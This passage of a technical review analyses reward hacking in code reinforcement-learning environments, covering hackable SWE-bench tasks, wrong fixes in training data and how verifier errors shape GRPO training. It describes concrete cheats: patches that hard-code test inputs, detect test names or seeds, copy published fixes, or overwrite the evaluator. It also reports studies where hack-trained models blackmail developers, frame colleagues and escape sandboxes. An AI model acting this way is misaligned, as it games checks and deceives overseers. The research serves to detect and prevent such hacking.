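Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many tasks accept a wrong patch. Let P* be the program with the reference fix and P′ the program with some other patch. Rajan calls the patch an exploit (a different sense from the one in security) if P′ passes all the task's tests and

∃x: P′(x) ≠ P*(x), or in words, the two programs behave differently on some input.

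A task is hackable if it accepts at least one exploit. A search that finds no input on which two programs differ doesn't prove that they behave alike, so it doesn't rule out an exploit.

The audit covered 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects, the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django. An attacker language model received the issue, the tests that had to start passing and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It was told to pass the tests without solving the issue, in up to three patches per task. Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both. For the second comparison, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked the ones the issue describes. The script ran twice on the reference program, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once on each patched program.

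The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of them, every passing patch was the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. On the other 11, or 22.4% of all tasks, the tests accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the reference fix.

Several of these patches were plain cheats. One Django issue concerned web responses built from a memoryview, a Python object that gives access to binary data. The test used the word "memoryview" as its data, so the patch returned that word whatever the memoryview contained. An Astropy patch searched the call stack for the names of two test functions and applied the fix only while one of them was running. Another was supposed to make classes inherit the documentation of their properties, but it handled only a property named "bar", the one in the test.

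Other patches are hard to call wrong. According to the issue in one Django task, the code should return an empty result when the caller passes an empty list of fields. The supposed exploit does exactly that, while the reference fix does it for any empty collection. Counting only the patches that a human reader judged to be real hacks lowers the rate from 22.4% to 16.3%.

A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more. Its figures here are averages over three runs:

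| Attacker | Tasks with a patch that differs on any input | Tasks with a patch that differs on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so a figure such as 57.8% depends on the attacker as well as the test suite. The bottom row is closest to training, because a model in training doesn't see the reference fix. It usually doesn't see the tests either, which rules out tricks such as looking for a test's name. But it gets many more than three attempts, and training reinforces the ones that pass.

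With the fix hidden, Sonnet 5.5 wrote 91 passing patches while trying to cheat, and 28 of them were the reference fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one, though the model may also have memorized the fix, since these tasks are public.

### Patches from models that were trying to solve the task

An attack shows what a test suite will accept, which may differ greatly from what models submit when nobody asks them to cheat. Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks. But Rajan's audit confirmed only 12 (0.9%) of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models as wrong. Rajan also cites an audit called TestJack, which rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs.

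The two audits covered different models and runs, but their rules for counting a patch as wrong probably explain more of the gap between their results. TestJack writes new tests for requirements that a patch may violate and rejects the patch if it fails a test that the reference fix passes. Rajan counts a patch as wrong only if it gives a different result on a requirement stated in the task and three model reviews all find it wrong. Rajan's 0.9% is a lower bound, and TestJack's 43.5% may include some patches that differ from the reference fix in harmless ways.

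Published results from 134 models and agents on SWE-bench Verified give indirect evidence. Their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap arises because any task Sonnet 5.5 could hack must have tests that can be passed. A modest effect remained after Rajan adjusted for this and pooled three runs of Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker.

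### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also applied the comparison to patches that developers had already used to train models. SWE-smith, a project that makes tasks by inserting bugs into working code, released 5,016 trajectories, or full records of an agent's attempts. Its developers had kept a trajectory only if the patch passed the task's tests, then fine-tuned a model on the collection, so the tests served as a reward. Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference fix and tested one of the remaining patches for each task, covering 12 projects. Rajan then repeated the procedure on five projects from R2E-Gym, whose tasks come from real changes to software.

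| Passing patches in the training data | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Patches compared | 873 | 485 |
| Different on any input | 60.7% | about 76% |
| Different on an input the issue describes | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 6.9% | 5.4% |

The figures shrink because each row sets a stricter condition. A patch can differ from the reference on an input the issue never mentions, where several results may be acceptable. Even on an input the issue describes, the two may differ only in ordering, formatting or a random draw. Of the 169 SWE-smith patches that differed on such inputs, the reviewer classed 60 as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

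R2E-Gym has more patches that differ from the reference fix than SWE-smith does, but a smaller share of them were judged wrong. Its reference fixes often add features, which programmers can implement in many valid ways, whereas a SWE-smith reference fix undoes a small inserted bug.

The reviewers were all language models, and no person checked any of the cases. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the verdicts in the table. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which didn't see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 SWE-smith patches that Opus had called wrong and called 32 more wrong. The rate of wrong patches is 6.4% if both models must call a patch wrong and 10.5% if either one is enough. Models from the same family also wrote the scripts, so the reviewers and the script writers may have missed the same faults.

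A few of the 60 wrong fixes look deliberate. One patch skips a comparison when given the exact path that the test checks. Another recognizes the random seeds used in the test and returns answers from a prepared table. Others do damage that the tests don't cover. One stops a server that issues access tokens from requiring an encrypted connection, and another makes a registry load 400 components instead of the 589 it should.

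In Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection from Nvidia, Rajan confirmed 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded attempts, or 2.3%. The rule for confirming them was stricter, so the lower figure doesn't show that the data are cleaner. In two of the nine tasks, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had bundled into the same change, so a patch that ignored the issue earned the full reward.

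Even a small share of wrong fixes may matter. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that 1% of hacked examples in fine-tuning data was enough for hacking to resurface in later reinforcement learning. But most of the wrong fixes in these collections may be honest mistakes, which may not teach a model to hack.

### Correct solutions that fail

Tests reject correct patches at least as readily as they accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details of one implementation. In 18.8%, they check for functions that the task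 description doesn't mention. The other 5.1% had other faults, some of which may lie in the description rather than the tests.

One task is to make the code checker Pylint read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the developers chose but the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two.

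The audit covered tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are an obvious cause of such trouble, so the 59.4% rate is a poor guide to the rest of the benchmark. Even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound, the 82 faulty ones make up about 16% of the full 500. When OpenAI built the benchmark, three experts reviewed every task to remove such faults.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement, turned out to reject some correct patches and accept some wrong ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Many of these have overly strict tests or leave requirements out of the description. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault that human reviewers named most often was low test coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The benchmark's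 maintainers have since spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, but Rajan still found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. In one task that required rewriting database queries, the exploit was a patch consisting of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### What an added test can do

The natural cure for a lax test suite is more tests. Let A(T) be the set of programs that pass every test in T, and add a test t:

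A(T ∪ {t}) ⊆ A(T)

Adding a test to a suite can't make it accept a program it previously rejected. The new test can therefore remove false positives (wrong programs that pass) or create false negatives (correct programs that fail), but it can't add false positives or remove false negatives. If the test is unsound, meaning it rejects some correct programs, the only way to accept them again is to loosen or delete a test, which may also readmit wrong programs.

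Language models write many unsound tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits it had found, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. One test asserted that Django's escape function decodes special characters in web pages, but the function is meant to encode them. The figure that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from this study.

Running each new test on the reference fix catches such mistakes with little compute, but it doesn't show that the test accepts other correct patches or rejects the exploit. Rajan used a model to predict whether each test would block its target exploit, then ran the tests. Of the 61 predictions that a test would block the exploit and that a run could check, 31 were right. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference fix, and in 16 it passed on both the fix and the exploit. In the run without the reference check,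 the model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one repair.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified on a larger scale. A model wrote tests that ran code the old tests had missed near the reference fix. It then wrote plausible but wrong variants of the fix, and added tests to catch any variant that still passed. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the old tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

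In one step of the procedure, a model looked for tests tied too closely to the reference fix and loosened them. Boxi Yu and colleagues then checked the results by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks still required details specific to that fix. They corrected these tests before counting the rejections. Without these corrections, the stronger suites could have rejected correct solutions to those tasks.

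Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In the paper's main example, a Django task involves moving a database password into an environment variable, which must be a string. Unlike the reference fix, 25 agent patches don't convert the password to a string, so they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. Those patches are wrong only if passwords are allowed to be numbers.

A designer who measures only one of the errors can easily make the other worse. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, repaired the verifiers of 102 command-line tasks. In some versions, they accepted a repair only if known good solutions still passed and a fresh attempt at the task succeeded. They then had Claude Opus 5 try each task honestly, and also attack it with the verifier's source code in view:

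| Repairs to the verifier | Tasks solved honestly | Tasks attacked successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| One, not validated | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| One, validated | 98.0% | 87.3% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and validated repair | 98.0% | 71.6% |

The single repair blocked more attacks when validation was skipped, but it also made about a tenth of the tasks unsolvable for an honest model. Repeated rounds of repair blocked more attacks than the unvalidated repair and left fewer tasks unsolvable, so the tradeoff between accepting wrong patches and rejecting correct ones isn't fixed. It depends on how hard the designer looks for exploits and how many good solutions are available to test the repairs.

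Before training began, Xiaomi's engineers checked for tests that were too weak or too strict. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, a coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent then received the patches, test results and full logs, along with the task's tests and reference fix. The auditor wrote down what a correct solution required before judging each attempt. A task went to further review if the auditor judged a passing patch wrong, since the tests may have been too weak, or a failing patch correct, since they may have been too strict. The engineers also ran the tests eight times with and without the reference fix, and excluded tasks whose results varied.

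The auditor is a language model and can be wrong, as Rajan's judge often was. But it has the results of real attempts, and its verdict leads to a review of the task, not directly to a reward. Using four different attempts can also help the engineers notice valid solutions that look nothing like the reference. Running new tests on the reference fix can't reveal those solutions.

### Copied fixes and interference

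A model can also pass the tests by copying a correct fix or interfering with the test run. Unlike wrong code in untested places, these methods don't rely on the tests covering only some inputs, so they would still work against a suite that ran every permitted input and checked each result correctly.

*MiMo-V2.6* gives examples of copying during Xiaomi's own training. When asked to fix an import error in the testing tool pytest, the model installed a newer release and read the corrected source. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, it downloaded the current version of the whole project. For a Django task, it looked up the original bug ticket and the changes linked to it.

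To prevent models from copying published fixes, Xiaomi's engineers deleted later project history, build logs and caches from each environment, and cut off network access to the fixes. They then repeatedly ran a separate agent to find remaining leaks, and closed them, until it found no more. During training, a grading model checked for copying and set the reward to zero when it found evidence. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout, although that figure excludes any the grader missed.

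Overly strict tests favor copying the developers' fix over solving the problem independently. In the Pylint task, an independent solution almost certainly fails, while a copy passes because it has the right function name. Suppose that seven of eight attempts solve the problem independently but fail on the name, and one copies the fix. Under the GRPO formula, the copy gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the seven correct solutions gets about −0.4. A model can pass with a fix it remembers as well as with one it downloads. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks rated almost impossible in the audit. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from Django's release history in its reasoning.

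To limit interference, such as deleting failing tests, Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier into a separate sandbox.

### Hacking that spreads beyond coding

A model that learns to cheat on tests may start to misbehave elsewhere. An Anthropic study reported this effect in November 2025. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced it in *Shallow Beliefs* with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted that the model could still pass by ending the program before any test ran or by hard-coding the expected answers.

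As the model learned to hack, its misbehaviour scores rose on a set of tests. These included one scenario where it could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and another where it could frame a human colleague for a financial violation to gain influence. In runs where the model never learned to hack, the scores did not rise. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but its misbehaviour scores were about the same as those of models that hadn't. This suggests that the spread from hacking to other misbehaviour depends on the model treating the hack as wrongdoing. If so, rewarding an honest but incomplete patch may not have the same effect as rewarding a deliberate cheat, even though the test suite wrongly accepts both.

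In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The starting model never made such attacks. When there was no clear grader to satisfy, the trained model appeared aligned, so ordinary tests of its behaviour showed little sign of the problem.

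## What wrong verdicts do to training

A wrong verdict changes a model only through GRPO's advantage, (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation). If every reward is 0 or 1, the advantage depends only on how many attempts in the group earned the reward. With n₊ rewarded attempts and n₋ unrewarded ones, it simplifies to

rewarded attempt: +√(n₋ / n₊)

unrewarded attempt: −√(n₊ / n₋)

In a group of 16 attempts, a rewarded attempt gets a weight of +3.87 if it is the only one rewarded, but only +1 if eight are. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the single success gets this large weight whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed it.

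Training reinforces a false positive exactly as much as a true success in the same group, and the false positive also weakens the reinforcement that the true success gets. A false negative makes a correct answer less likely. How much harm these errors do over a whole training run depends heavily on whether the model can learn to cause or avoid them.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the simplest case, a verifier that errs at random. They describe it by a number called Youden's index:

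J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct attempts that earn the reward, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect attempts that do. J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect verifier has J = 1. If J = 0, correct and incorrect attempts earn the reward equally often, and if J is negative, incorrect attempts earn it more often.

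On average, a correct attempt earns J more reward than an incorrect one. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, gives the difference in their average advantage, J/σ. Rad and colleagues then treat training as a continuous process and derive how the probability p of a wrong answer changes over time:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, and every factor except J is positive. Wrong answers therefore become rarer during training if J is above 0 and more common if J is below 0. In this theory, a verifier with J = 0.5 slows learning but leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one.

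To test how wrong verdicts affect training, Rad and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, flipping the test suite's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
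| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The claim that noise only slows learning is less well supported, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because the formula also depends on σ. A model that is right 12.8% of the time earns a reward on about 4% of its attempts if the verifier rejects 70% of correct answers, and on about 74% if it accepts 70% of wrong ones. σ is 0.19 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so the formula predicts that learning starts 2.3 times faster with the false negatives. The real difference should be smaller, since nearly three-quarters of the groups of eight in the run with false negatives would contain no reward and so provide no training signal. Once the model is right more than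 half the time, the formula predicts faster learning with the false positives instead.

That may explain a conflicting result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on grade-school math problems in which random false negatives harmed training more than random false positives. The formula predicts this if the model already solved most of the problems when training began.

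Models differ in how much random error they tolerate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of training questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if the trainer penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles on a mixture of right and wrong answers, in proportions that depend on J.

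All of this assumes that incorrect attempts are all equally likely to be misjudged, and that the same is true among correct attempts. Test suites violate this assumption because a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, and a crash oracle with a faulty harness is just as consistent.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into a verifier on purpose. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. Each run lasted 500 steps and used a variant of GRPO. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new sums:

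| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
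| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models began at 20.6% and 16.2%. Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models stopped using the format that the verifier rejected and then improved as usual. They adapted even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive words. A model can't adapt this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, because nothing it tries on those problems earns a reward.

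False positives that the model could learn to trigger did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one, nearly every attempt earned the reward after about 50 training steps. The rewards within a group were then equal, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled.

The two trigger words had very different effects because each led the models to answer in a different way. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of mostly correct arithmetic, while those rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program and made up its output. In Egashira and colleagues' example, the made-up output is −33.054, while the correct answer is 79.637. The verifier rewarded these answers anyway, so the models lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

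### Why the starting error rate misleads

A verifier's false-positive rate at the start of training is measured on the untrained model's answers. If the model learns to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the rate can rise from nearly zero to nearly one without any change to the verifier.

To predict which errors do the most damage, Egashira and colleagues measured two properties of a trigger before training: how often it appears in the model's answers, and its conditional advantage. They calculate the conditional advantage by scoring all answers with a perfect verifier and averaging the advantages of those that contain the trigger. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained models with various three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

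| Phrase that earns the reward | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" and "to the result" were about equally common at the start, but rewarding them had different effects. The model rewarded for "reason step by" collapsed into repeating its instructions instead of answering. The model rewarded for "to the result" plateaued, using the phrase while adding numbers correctly. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rare enough that the model dropped it and learned the task.

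A verifier with a lower error rate can do more harm. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed all their estimates in one direction. An error that harms one model can be harmless to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect on it.

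Arunkumar and colleagues found a measurement that predicts damage to training better than a verifier's error rate does. They trained models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features of the request that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check every explanation exactly. For each flawed verifier, they measured the selection error, which is the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score. They also checked whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

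One flawed verifier checked only that the named features were enough to determine the decision. A model can pass this check by naming nearly every feature, and the trained model largely did so. Its score from the verifier reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Another verifier used outdated rules and gave many wrong scores, but it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and training against it did no measurable harm. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so an error that leaves their order unchanged has little effect on training.

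In the main set of runs, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, for the same amount of misranking. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with other software and models, scoring too high still did more damage, but the size of the damage changed.

### Weak tests on real coding tasks

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more per exercise, and these catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept.

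Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises for 400 steps, using either the original tests or only the extra tests as the reward. Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each version with five random seeds. Zhang also preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and the standards for answering them before collecting the data.

The model trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On 292 problems that neither model had trained on, the model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 on that gap. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points was acceptable. That threshold is fairly loose, because training raised accuracy by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points, and even a 0.75-point loss would be a substantial part of that gain.

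Some of the extra reward was deserved. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.6% were truly wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as an incorrect extra test or an input that the exercise did not allow. The share of truly wrong programs was 68.8% before Zhang refined the rules for excluding such cases. For two other models, with 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, the shares were 45.4% and 62.8%.

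False positives made up about 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to count as growth. Their share should have grown if the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests. It also didn't grow in 800-step runs with the two other models, although for the smaller one the experiment could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points.

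The untrained models also made these mistakes. When Zhang sampled their programs and kept those that passed the weak tests, the same wrong outputs usually appeared at least as often as in the trained models' programs. In the exercise that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from one another, so the model had not settled on a single trick.

This also makes the false positives easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The result predicted which exercises would reward wrong code during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests of the worst 18 exercises would remove about half the false positives.

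### How the two results fit together

In the arithmetic experiments, one word earned the reward on every problem, so a model earned more by producing it more often. But the weak tests in MBPP accept different mistakes on different exercises. Code that doesn't handle an empty list may pass the three tests of one exercise and fail those of the next, so training has no single habit to reinforce.

The advantage formula adds to this protection, because when a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, they all get the same positive advantage and the reward doesn't favour the wrong ones. The exception is a group in which every passing program is wrong. These were 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass in Zhang's main runs, but the habits they reinforced evidently didn't carry over to other exercises.

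Egashira and colleagues found a similar result with an error that was hard to exploit. When the verifier rewarded any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and the error only delayed training. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, likewise find that false positives lead to plateaus or collapse mainly when the model can find and repeat whatever triggers them.

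Coding tasks can contain such triggers too. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program evaluating its code. By the end, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Overwriting the evaluator works on every task, just as "python" did. Zhang's finding therefore applies to weak tests that miss a small model's ordinary mistakes, and gives little reassurance about a stronger model that discovers a general way to cheat.

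Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe the same contrast mathematically. Let q be the false share, the fraction of rewarded answers that are wrong. For correct answers, wrong answers that earn the reward, and rejected answers, let g, h and n be the average directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each kind more likely. In their simplified model of training, the false share grows exactly when

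(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term shows whether the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours rewarded mistakes over correct answers. It can be negative, in which case learning the task also removes the mistakes. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so if the directions stay the same, mistakes become harder to remove as they become more common.

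In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy rose throughout when the false share started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when it started at 0.5. They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

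The training record alone could not have revealed this failure. Moya and colleagues prove that if two situations differ only in which rewarded answers are correct, training produces the same record of prompts, answers and rewards in both. When they checked a random quarter of the rewarded answers for correctness and adjusted training accordingly, the same model reached 95.2%.

### When true successes are rare

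The false share at the start of training depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on how often the verifier errs. If a fraction s of attempts truly succeed, then

false share = FPR × (1 − s) / [FPR × (1 − s) + TPR × s]

where FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates. As an illustration, take a verifier that rewards 2% of failed attempts and never rejects a success. These error rates are invented for the example and do not come from any real crash oracle or test suite. Out of 10,000 attempts, the rewards would be as follows:

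| Attempts that truly succeed | True successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | False share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 120 | 3% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row (J = 0.98), but a larger share of its rewards is false when the model rarely succeeds. A model searching well-tested software for an unknown bug might succeed in 1% of attempts, while one writing code for moderately difficult tasks might succeed in 40%. With identical error rates, about two-thirds of the crash rewards would be false, compared with only 3% of the test rewards. Even an accurate crash oracle can therefore be an unreliable reward when bugs are rare. A test suite has the same problem on tasks the model almost never solves, as on the TACO benchmark, where most of the programs that passed were wrong.

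If 40% of attempts succeed, a verifier could reward about one in 28 failed attempts and still keep false rewards to 5% of all rewards. If only 1% succeed, it could reward no more than about one in 1,900 failed attempts.

If 1% of attempts succeed, about 38% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one reward. In 61% of those groups, every reward would be false. Often only one attempt in such a group would be rewarded, and it would get the maximum advantage of +3.87.

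If the false crashes were random, the model could still learn. In a large group, a rewarded attempt would get an advantage of about +5.7, but 98% of failed attempts would get about −0.17, so the average advantage for failed attempts would be slightly negative. This agrees with the result of Rad and colleagues for a positive J. The outcome could be very different if most of the false crashes had one cause, such as a mistake in the harness that an easy input triggers. Every attempt that used the mistake would get +5.7, the same as a real discovery. These attempts would also be about twice as common as real discoveries at the start, and much easier to repeat.

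False negatives make false positives more harmful. If the oracle in the example also missed half of the real bugs, the false share at a 1% success rate would rise from 66% to 80%. *MiMo-V2.6* states that either kind of error corrupts the training gradient, the direction in which training changes the model.

Wang and colleagues propose giving every rewarded attempt the same weight, however rare success is within its group. In their tests of a small model on eight mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 34.2% for ordinary GRPO. In bug finding, the change would limit the influence of a lone false crash and a lone real discovery equally, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

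Raising the success rate reduces the share of rewards that are false. Telling the model which function contains the bug, as Xiaomi does, should raise the success rate, although it removes part of the search that the model might otherwise learn. A designer can also check the rewarded attempts more carefully. At a success rate of 1%, the example oracle would reward only about 3 of every 100 attempts, compared with about 41 for the test suite at 40%, so rerunning each of the oracle's rewarded crashes under a stricter check might be practical.

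Occasional checks may not be enough once a model can trigger false positives at will. Egashira and colleagues largely prevented the plateaus by using a perfect verifier on one step in ten, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python".

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares the same model trained under a crash reward and under a test reward with matched error rates. The table of training outcomes in Gupta and Joshi's survey includes unit tests, answer checkers and model judges, but no crash oracle. They also report that nobody has yet studied how verifier errors affect training on long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, which is how models usually search for bugs. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 with both kinds of reward, but in the same run and without varying the errors.

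A fair comparison of crash oracles and unit tests would have to match success rates as well as error rates. If the model succeeded in 1% of its bug searches and 40% of its coding tasks, the experiment would mainly measure the difference in difficulty. The errors would also have to be equally easy to learn. For example, an experimenter could give each verifier one false trigger that works on every task, then repeat the runs with the same number of false rewards assigned at random.

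## Test writers paid to break code

Several training methods apply a test reward and something like a crash reward to the same programs. One model earns reward for writing code that passes tests, and another for writing tests that the code fails.

The test writer's reward resembles a crash reward because one failing case is enough to earn it. A test consists of an input x and an expected output y, and a program C fails it if C(x) ≠ y. The test writer must supply both x and y, whereas a crash oracle needs only an input. If y is wrong, failing the test is not evidence of a bug in C.

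Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and a faulty program drops repeated numbers:

| Test | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 1] should give [1, 2] | Passes | Passes |
| [3, 1, 3] should give [1, 3, 3] | Fails | Passes |
| [2, 1] should give [2, 1] | Fails | Fails |
| [3, 1, 3] should give [1, 3] | Passes | Fails |

The test that expects [1, 3, 3] exposes the bug, but the one that expects [2, 1] is wrong, and every correct program fails it. If any failure earned the reward, both tests would earn the same, and a test writer could produce wrong tests for every task without searching for bugs. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, therefore ignore failures on tests with wrong expected outputs, because otherwise "a false assertion could manufacture an apparent kill" (a kill is the detection of a faulty program).

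The counterfeit does less harm to the model that writes code. If that model's reward is the share of tests passed, a test that every program fails lowers all the scores by the same proportion and leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The last test in the table does more harm to that model because it scores the faulty program above the correct one. Models tend to write such tests when they copy what the code does into the expected output. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites research showing that tests written after the code catch 14% of faults, while tests written independently catch 25%.

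### ATGen

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, trained a model to write one test at a time, given a problem and a faulty program. The reward has three equally weighted parts:

R = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × attack + w₃ × format

The accuracy reward is 1 if the test's expected output matches the output of a reference solution, a program accepted as correct. The attack reward is 1 if the faulty program fails the test and the expected output is correct, so a test with a wrong expected output earns neither reward. The format reward is for a properly laid out answer.

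The training data were 16,822 pairs of a competition-style problem and a faulty program written by GPT-4o-mini. On 911 other pairs, the results were as follows:

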